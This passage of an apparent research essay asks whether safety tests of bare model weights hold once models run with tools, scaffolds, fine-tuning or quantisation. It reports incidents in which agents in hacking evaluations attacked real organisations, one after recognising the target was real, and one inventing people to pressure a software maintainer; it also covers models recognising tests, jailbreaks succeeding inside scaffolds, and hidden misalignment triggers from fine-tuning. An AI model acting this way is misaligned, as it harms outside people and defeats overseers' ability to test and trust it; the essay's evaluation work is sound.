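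Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the numbers a model computes as it runs. The further those numbers lie along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal and the more readily the model refuses. Gupta and colleagues found only partial support for this in their five models, but in four of them the signal was weaker when tools were present. In all five, the signal also tended to be weaker in runs with forbidden calls. A randomly chosen run with a forbidden call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one between 76% and 86% of the time, depending on the model.

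They then reset the signal to its level in chat and ran the models again. This prevented 90% of Gemma's forbidden calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. When a model still made a call, it was forbidden at least 80% of the time. So the signal mainly affects whether a model acts and does little to make its actions safer. Most of the failures in the other four models have some other cause, which the experiment didn't identify.

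### Newer and larger models

These five models date from 2024 and 2025, and all are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Every run included tools, so they didn't compare chat with tool use. Instead, they checked whether the model's final text refused a request after its tool calls had already carried out the forbidden action. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence about plain requests.

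Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The share of text refusals with a forbidden call was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other four models fell in between. With safety reminders in the prompt, the shares ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

Some of these runs may be less serious than they sound. A model might have fetched confidential records, recognised what they were and declined to reveal them. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the tool, because a model can still keep a record private after reading it but can't recall an email after sending it.

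Claude's lead is also open to interpretation. Under the neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the harmful runs, against 21% to 33% for the other models. But it used no tools at all in 74% of those runs, and among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and has no better grasp of the rules. That may be too harsh, because using no tools is the right response to a harmful request, and looking only at runs with a call excludes the cases in which Claude responded that way. To tell good judgment from a general reluctance to use tools, one would need to know how often Claude also used none on legitimate requests.

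The experiment also included a filter between the model and its tools that blocked forbidden calls. With the filter in place, leaks of personal data fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 points. The weights still produced attempts at forbidden calls about as often as without the filter, though the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than 10 points.

Longer tasks seem to weaken refusals further. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, put harmful questions directly to seven open-weight models, and then to research agents built on the same weights. The agents plan a search, browse the web and write a report. Between 2% and 19% of the models' direct responses contained no refusal phrase, compared with between 49% and 89% of the agents' responses. This measure is crude, because a long report can withhold the dangerous part without using a standard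 refusal phrase. When another model judged the responses, the increase was smaller, from about 1% or less to between 10% and 63%.

The increase came mainly from dividing the work. In a further test, the models complied with about 10% of the harmful questions when asked directly. Adding a role such as "planner" or "writing assistant" raised the rate to between 13% and 22%. When each role instead received a task derived from the question, the rate was between 51% and 76%. Many of those tasks may have looked harmless in isolation, so carrying one out is not always a failure of judgment. However, the model still wrote the report even when measurements inside it indicated that, by the writing stage, it represented the accumulated material as harmful.

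### When the permissions were real

In most of these experiments, the tools were simulated or the model's calls to them had no real effect. But in two sets of safety tests between April and July 2026, agents with working tools and live internet access acted against real people and companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first set. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and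 monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products.

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data in one database. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in that run, it had written in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, broke into one company's application, identified the target as real and stopped.

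The configuration caused much of this. Without the internet connection, none of the models could have reached a real target, and the false statement in the prompt gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the game. The prompt also did not limit where they could look. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but its own statement is the only evidence for this.

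The weights contributed too, since the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Each model faced a different scenario, though, and Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Its explanation for Opus 4.7 is also incomplete. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, the model assumed real systems were part of the challenge, but it reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

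The second set of tests took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates leading models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents used the connection AISI had given them and did not break out of the test environment.

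Willison considers the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. Those settings did make it possible, but they weren't enough to produce it, because 112 runs with the same internet access had no such action. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. If the settings alone had been responsible, the actions would probably have been spread more evenly across the models.

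That still doesn't give a reliable rate for each set of weights. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. And a more capable model gets further with any plan, so part of the difference between models may reflect skill rather than a greater tendency to break rules.

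For a certifier, the errors in the set-up matter as much as the behaviour. Anthropic wrongly believed that its test machines had no internet connection, and AISI gave some of its agents a faulty prompt. Both organisations made these mistakes even though they controlled their own tests and had every reason to get the details right. A certificate that depends on a foreign ministry's description of its own tools and permissions would be open to the same kind of error.

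### Is the gap closing?

A developer could reply that this problem is temporary. Companies once trained models mostly to refuse in conversation but now also train them on agentic tasks, so the gap between chat and tool use should shrink. Some evidence supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely refused a request in words after already carrying it out with a tool. The newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was the only one that stopped. Mythos 5.2 went outside its test enclosure far less often than the version before it.

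Training can help, at least in small models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several open-weight models on plain-text refusals, then tested whether they would call a tool for a harmful request. In three models, the refusals carried over to tool calls without harming the legitimate tool use tested. But the same training made Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stop calling tools even for harmless requests, and made Qwen 2.5 7B repeat the same fragments of a tool call. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once, so another run might turn out differently.

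In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that safety training on chat made a misbehaving model act well in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks. Such a model would pass a test in chat because its training resembled the test.

Progress also differs widely between companies. Cartagena and Teixeira tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the same two days, and found that 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came after it had already made a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Newer models don't always behave better, either. Mythos 5 is more recent than Opus 4.7, yet it took most of the actions that AISI recorded. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models that had alignment training.

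Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Cartagena and Teixeira tested successive generations of one company's models, so their results can't show whether the gap between refusals in chat and refusals with tools is changing over time. It has probably narrowed for some developers. A certifier could confirm that for a particular model only by testing it with tools. Even then, the result would hold only for the tools tested, and each operator chooses its own.

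## How much of the difference between a bare and a scaffolded model is real?

When a model is tested inside the system that will run it, the scaffold can change the test as well as the model's behaviour. If a model scores 90% on a safety benchmark when queried directly and 80% inside a scaffold, the scaffold may have made the model less safe, or it may have garbled the questions before they reached the model.

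In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tried to tell the two apart. He put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The models were the February 2026 versions of Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. He preregistered the study by publicly recording his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result afterwards. He later replaced the main statistical model, but he lists this and other departures from the plan.

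The questions came from four benchmarks, the first three of which are multiple choice. In BBQ, the model reads a short passage about people from different social groups and picks which of them did something. When the passage doesn't say, the unbiased answer is "unknown". TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user reveals their views before asking for an opinion, and the model fails if it picks the answer that would please them. The model might have picked that answer anyway, so a perfect score isn't the ideal. The last benchmark combines XSTest with OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and tests whether the model refuses the right requests.

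In the direct condition, the model received the benchmark's instructions and one question, and answered once. The scaffolds worked as follows.

ReAct asks the model to write down a thought, choose an action and read the result, for up to five rounds. The model could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search through the text of the prompt. The scaffold called the model again only after the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. The other runs were single calls with some extra instructions.

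In the multi-agent scaffold, one agent drafts an answer. A second agent, the same model with a different system prompt, criticises the draft for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false. The first agent may then revise the draft once.

In map-reduce, one call breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question without seeing the others. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, then makes the choice.

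### Opposite effects in one average

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras set a margin of two percentage points either way for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct access. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to fit inside that margin. This is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is small. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met the standard, but map-reduce was 7.3 points lower than direct access, far outside the margin.

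The sycophancy results show why an average can't justify extending a bare model's certificate to the first two scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not simply please the user. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because the answers collected under its name came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
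| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The pooled change is close to zero, but the typical model moved almost nine points up or down. Llama's improvement does not help a ministry that runs Opus in this scaffold. A certificate has to hold for every configuration it covers, and an average can stay level even when some of those configurations fail badly.

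Llama's gain also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. When queried directly, it pleased the user 89% of the time, so a scaffold that only scrambled some of its answers would make it look more independent.

The two scaffolds that passed the equivalence test also changed scores on individual benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold raised scores on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points and lowered them on BBQ by about 7.5. ReAct lowered scores on the refusal benchmark by 5.2 points and barely affected the others. Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, only four stayed within the two-point margin. Even when a benchmark score is steady, many individual answers can change. On a control test of factual questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by less than a point, but 30.9% of the items switched between right and wrong.

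Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Even a harmful scaffold explains little of the variation, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and most of the variation in such data is between individual answers. The four averages above are enough to produce a figure of about 0.5%, although one of them means an extra unsafe answer in every 14. The benchmark's share is larger mostly because some tests are harder than others, with models passing about 91% of BBQ directly and 34% of the sycophancy items. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four conditions were 47.5 points apart.

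### Can one number rank models by safety?

A certifier would find it convenient to combine such results into a single safety score for each set of weights. Whether that works depends on how far the models' scores would keep their relative positions under other scaffolds and benchmarks. Gringras measures this with a generalizability coefficient,

*G* = *σ*²ₘ / (*σ*²ₘ + *σ*²ₑ),

where *σ*²ₘ is the variance due to stable differences between models and *σ*²ₑ is the variance in their average scores due to the particular scaffolds and benchmarks used. A *G* of 1 means that the choice of tests has no effect on how the models compare, and a *G* of 0 means that the comparison reflects nothing else.

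He estimates *G* at 0.251. Stable differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for differences that come from the choice of tests. He projects that more testing would raise *G* slowly, to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks.

However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 (worthless) to 0.879 (very good) because the calculation rests on only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. So the estimate of 0.251 doesn't establish that a combined score is unreliable. Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score without better evidence. *G* also concerns comparisons between models, while a certifier usually has to decide whether one model meets a fixed standard.

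### The missing answer options

Map-reduce had the largest effect, but part of that effect came from a fault in the measurement. When the model split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the inputs to the first worker, three to the second and five to the third. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to convert their answers into a letter.

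To estimate how much question format matters, he gave five models 220 matched items in two versions, with and without answer options. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with options (57.1% safe answers, against 42.1% for Opus) and Opus without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

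These gaps of about 5 to 20 points combine the effects of question format and scoring method. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, but a language model graded the open answers and may have been more lenient. A certificate that states a score would therefore also need to specify the question format and the scoring method.

But the format experiment doesn't explain why map-reduce lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, because removing the options raised those scores. They more likely fell because the final call had to match the workers' answers to loosely related sub-questions with options the workers had never seen. Gringras tested the role of the options more directly by adding them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions each model answered safely.

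| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, while Llama recovered none. This is the closest the study comes to showing how much of the loss is an artefact and how much is real. The split is only approximate, because the added note may itself have helped, and it covers only two benchmarks.

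The artefact can matter in practice too. Few people give an office assistant multiple-choice questions, but a scaffold that drops the answer options may also drop the conditions people attach to their requests. In the research agents that Chen and colleagues tested, dividing a harmful request into separate tasks similarly hid its overall purpose from the model doing each part.

Lost answer options can't explain the other scaffolds' effects. The multi-agent scaffold's critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passages contained the answer, and raised it slightly on questions whose passages didn't. To test whether the critic's instructions were responsible, Gringras built three four-call chains that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias or misconceptions. The mildest version changed each model's BBQ score by less than four points. The most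 aggressive lowered scores by between 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, largely because models answered "unknown" to questions they could have answered. An equally strong instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 18.7 points.

These changes in behaviour are real, but whether they make a model less safe is debatable, since the models mainly became too cautious. The wording inside a scaffold mattered more than the number of calls, so a certificate that covered "any four-step review chain" would cover chains with very different results.

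Scoring software can also create a false difference. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, two appeared to be 48 points apart on factual questions. The program that extracted the chosen answer's letter had been reading the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as option I. Correcting the error reduced the gap to 15 points. In the main study, replacing the language-model judge with a search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

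### Scaffolds and harmful requests

Gringras measured fairly mild forms of misbehaviour and left out help with weapons, hacking and deception. His scaffolds were simple, with no web search or document retrieval, so the small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that use such tools. He worked alone and built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. The loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points and clearly significant when Opus is excluded, but the software could favour Opus in subtler ways, and he asks for another team to repeat the work.

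Results on his refusal benchmark suggest what the milder tests may miss. Map-reduce raised the overall score by about eight points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, but Llama's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger effects on such requests. They gave four GPT models 50 requests to make a chemical compound more harmful, first directly and then inside five scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. A request counted as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer. For GPT-5.2, 2% of the requests succeeded both when asked directly and inside a scaffold called STELLA, but 20% succeeded in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent.

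The requests were open questions in both settings and the same judges scored the answers, so missing options can't explain the difference. However, the judges were all instances of GPT-5.5, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work. Lee and colleagues also didn't determine which part of each scaffold made the difference.

Newer models resisted plain requests better. DrugAgent raised the rate by 46 points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 for GPT-6-Luna. But an automated attack that rewrote each request based on the model's earlier replies succeeded on 2% of requests to the bare GPT-6-Luna and on 8% to 30% inside the scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests to the bare model and on 38% to 60% inside the scaffolds. The researchers ran the attack only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a certifier who attacked only the bare GPT-5.5 would have greatly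 underestimated how often the attack succeeds inside a scaffold.

Other scaffolds make models safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes one that adds a separate step for reasoning about safety and makes refusal one of the actions an agent can choose. With this scaffold, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing 0% of harmful tasks to refusing over 90%. Some of that increase may come from how refusals are counted, since an agent with no refusal action has no clean way to refuse. But GPT-4o's harm score also fell from 0.31 to 0.07, which suggests that it did behave more safely.

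These results don't contradict Gringras, who used plainer scaffolds and milder tests. In both his study and Lee and colleagues' study, the effect depended on the combination of model, scaffold and request, and neither provides a way to predict it without running the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A certifier could test the exact configuration that will run, including the wording of every internal prompt. The only remaining difference would be that the requests come from testers. Any feature of the input that distinguishes tests from ordinary use can affect the output, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

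Leading models are good at spotting such features. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use. They report the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, though Anthropic's newest was also its largest. Using different transcripts, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks.

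The measurement also has problems. Every judge found conversations written by Claude models more like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change how models rank. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their figures show what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted.

How often models suspect, without prompting, that they are being tested varies greatly between tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for signs of this suspicion in the written reasoning of 15 models, and for 11 of them the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very little. Tests of alignment seem to arouse more suspicion. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being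 evaluated in up to a third of the runs that tested it for scheming. According to Anthropic, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These are all minimum figures, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined.

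Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters to a certifier only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. In several other experiments, researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments are stronger evidence of a causal link, but they don't show how often the effect occurs when nobody alters the signals.

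If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, the results can be badly distorted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of comparable real situations, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. The certifier will measure a rate of 0.5%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's hacking tests.

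*A Calibrated Instrument* reports, citing Anthropic, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. The reader of a certificate would then know how much to trust it, but still wouldn't know the true rate.

Testers can also build tests from records of real use. In one method, they take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they had replaced the last nine messages, so they advise using conversations from models in the same family as the one being tested. A company can take those from its own customers, but a foreign certifier would have to ask the ministry that runs the system for its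 records.

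## Does a test result survive fine-tuning and compression of the weights?

In almost all the experiments so far, the weights stayed the same while something around them changed. Operators who hold a copy of the weights often change those too. A ministry might fine-tune its office model on its own letters, then compress it to run on cheaper machines. The certifier would not have tested the resulting weights.

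Changing the original weights *W* gives new weights *W*′ = *W* + Δ, and the common methods differ in how they produce Δ. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the operator trains while the original ones stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA, the change to each matrix of weights is Δ = (*α*/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is their narrow dimension and *α* sets the strength. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an *r* of 8, the operator trains about 65,000 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Merging combines models of the same design, usually by averaging their weights. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, so Δ is the rounding error. Using 4 bits per weight allows 16 values and shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size.

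A certificate can identify a file of weights by its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if even one bit does. Full fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all write a new file, so the fingerprint no longer matches. But it also stops matching if someone saves the same numbers in another file format, which doesn't affect behaviour. An adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original file's fingerprint, because operators often keep the adapter in a separate file and load it alongside the original. An inspector would therefore have to fingerprint everything the computer loads. Even then, the inspector couldn't tell from a mismatch alone whether someone had harmlessly converted the file or stripped the model of its refusals.

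Researchers are developing ways to identify a model even after its weights have been changed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks built into the weights and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These methods might show that an altered copy descends from a certified model, but not that it is still safe.

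### Harmless training data, fewer refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable this is. They trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from versions of either Alpaca or Dolly without safety questions. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Together with a further experiment, this produced 150 copies. They then gave the models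 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

Every combination of model and dataset fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after fine-tuning. The results also varied between runs that differed only in the random seed. The gap was largest for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, where one copy fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. An operator who followed a certifier's recipe exactly could therefore still get a noticeably less safe copy than the certifier's.

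A further experiment kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the original answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less damage, so the damage seems to come from new content or style in the data rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions published before instruction training. If they used those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer requests at all. The count is also a poor measure of how bad the answers were. When asked for insults to use against a relative, the fine-tuned Llama produced a harmless remark about the economy, which the scoring model counted as fulfilling the request.

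GPT-4o mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface, probably because OpenAI applies safety measures during or after such training. A company that keeps the weights on its servers can check every modified copy. This is an advantage for a certifier, but outsiders can't see what the company does.

### Lost refusals can come back

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that very little fine-tuning can make a model much less safe. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also gave a copy extra safety training first, which lowered its rate to 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised it to 85.7%.

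Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm largely intact but disconnects it from the output. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model's internal values pointed to the opening words of a refusal rather than those of a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew more and ended up stronger. They also measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, while the same measure for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

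To test the explanation, they copied the state of the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the next word depends almost entirely on that state, and copying it was bound to carry the refusal over.

The recovery results are more convincing. Retraining on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model from scratch what is harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning. Without retraining, starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with extra safety training.

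So an operator who wants a safe model can repair one with few resources. But the repaired copy has new weights, and a 0% rate of harmful responses to a list of plainly harmful requests doesn't show that the repair works in other cases.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Some fine-tuning does more than weaken refusals. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to lie, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. Developers have several remedies, such as diluting the bad data with good data or training on good data afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether these remedies remove the misalignment or only hide it.

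The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and applied a remedy. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question 100 times in the ordinary way and 100 times with a context that resembled the bad training data. For most of the code experiments, that context was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text. This prompt contained no request for bad behaviour, and an unmodified GPT-4o showed none under it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, as judged by another model.

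| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With the triggering context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
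| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

For the last row, the triggering context was a remark that the answer was for a class.

Diluting the data made the models look sound on ordinary questions but left a serious fault. Later training on good data worked much better. The remaining 0.4% is roughly ten of 2,400 answers, on two of the eight questions. I would count that as a largely successful repair, though a certifier who ran only the ordinary questions couldn't have distinguished it from the failed repairs.

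A topic, as well as a format, can trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The trained model then misbehaved under several harmless prompts. It misbehaved most when told not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which is close to the wording in Grok's instructions of July 2025. The unmodified GPT-4.1 did not misbehave under that prompt. This shows that the same instruction can be harmless with one set of weights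 and harmful with another, though it doesn't explain what happened to Grok.

These experiments used a large proportion of deliberately bad data, and the researchers call their set-up small-scale and artificial. Real training data probably contains far fewer bad examples. Still, the result makes it harder to certify a modified model without seeing the data it was fine-tuned on, because the most likely triggers resemble that data. The researchers trained both models through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, which didn't prevent the problem.

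### Compressed and merged copies

Quantisation seems less risky than fine-tuning, since it involves no further training. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it makes models refuse less or more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) suggests why they disagreed. The preregistered study compared three small chat models with their quantised copies on the same prompts.

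He began with 8-bit copies, which round the weights so finely that behaviour should hardly change. When he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, few of the continuations matched the original model's word for word, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. But the changes went both ways, and the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. So a certifier would learn little from finding that a copy answered some prompts differently.

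Compressing the weights to 4 bits shifted the results of two of the three models, in opposite directions. With the compliant opening supplied, Qwen 2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Measured with human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. On 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening, Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no significant shift in either test.

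Kaya tested whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error mattered by keeping its size fixed and rearranging it. Shuffled errors shifted the models by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift. The effect therefore depends on which weights move in which direction, so two copies with the same number of bits per weight can differ. One format that uses 5 bits per weight raised Qwen 2.5's harmful rate by 4.1 points, while another 5-bit format, the popular Q4_K_M, shifted neither Qwen 2.5 nor Llama.

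Other compression methods can do much more damage. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 11 copies of small models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods. Seven kept or improved their text quality score, but their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on quality, while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model, so the higher quality score probably reflects a change in style, which makes the score an even poorer guide to safety. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical test under 4-bit compression also had the largest drop in refusals.

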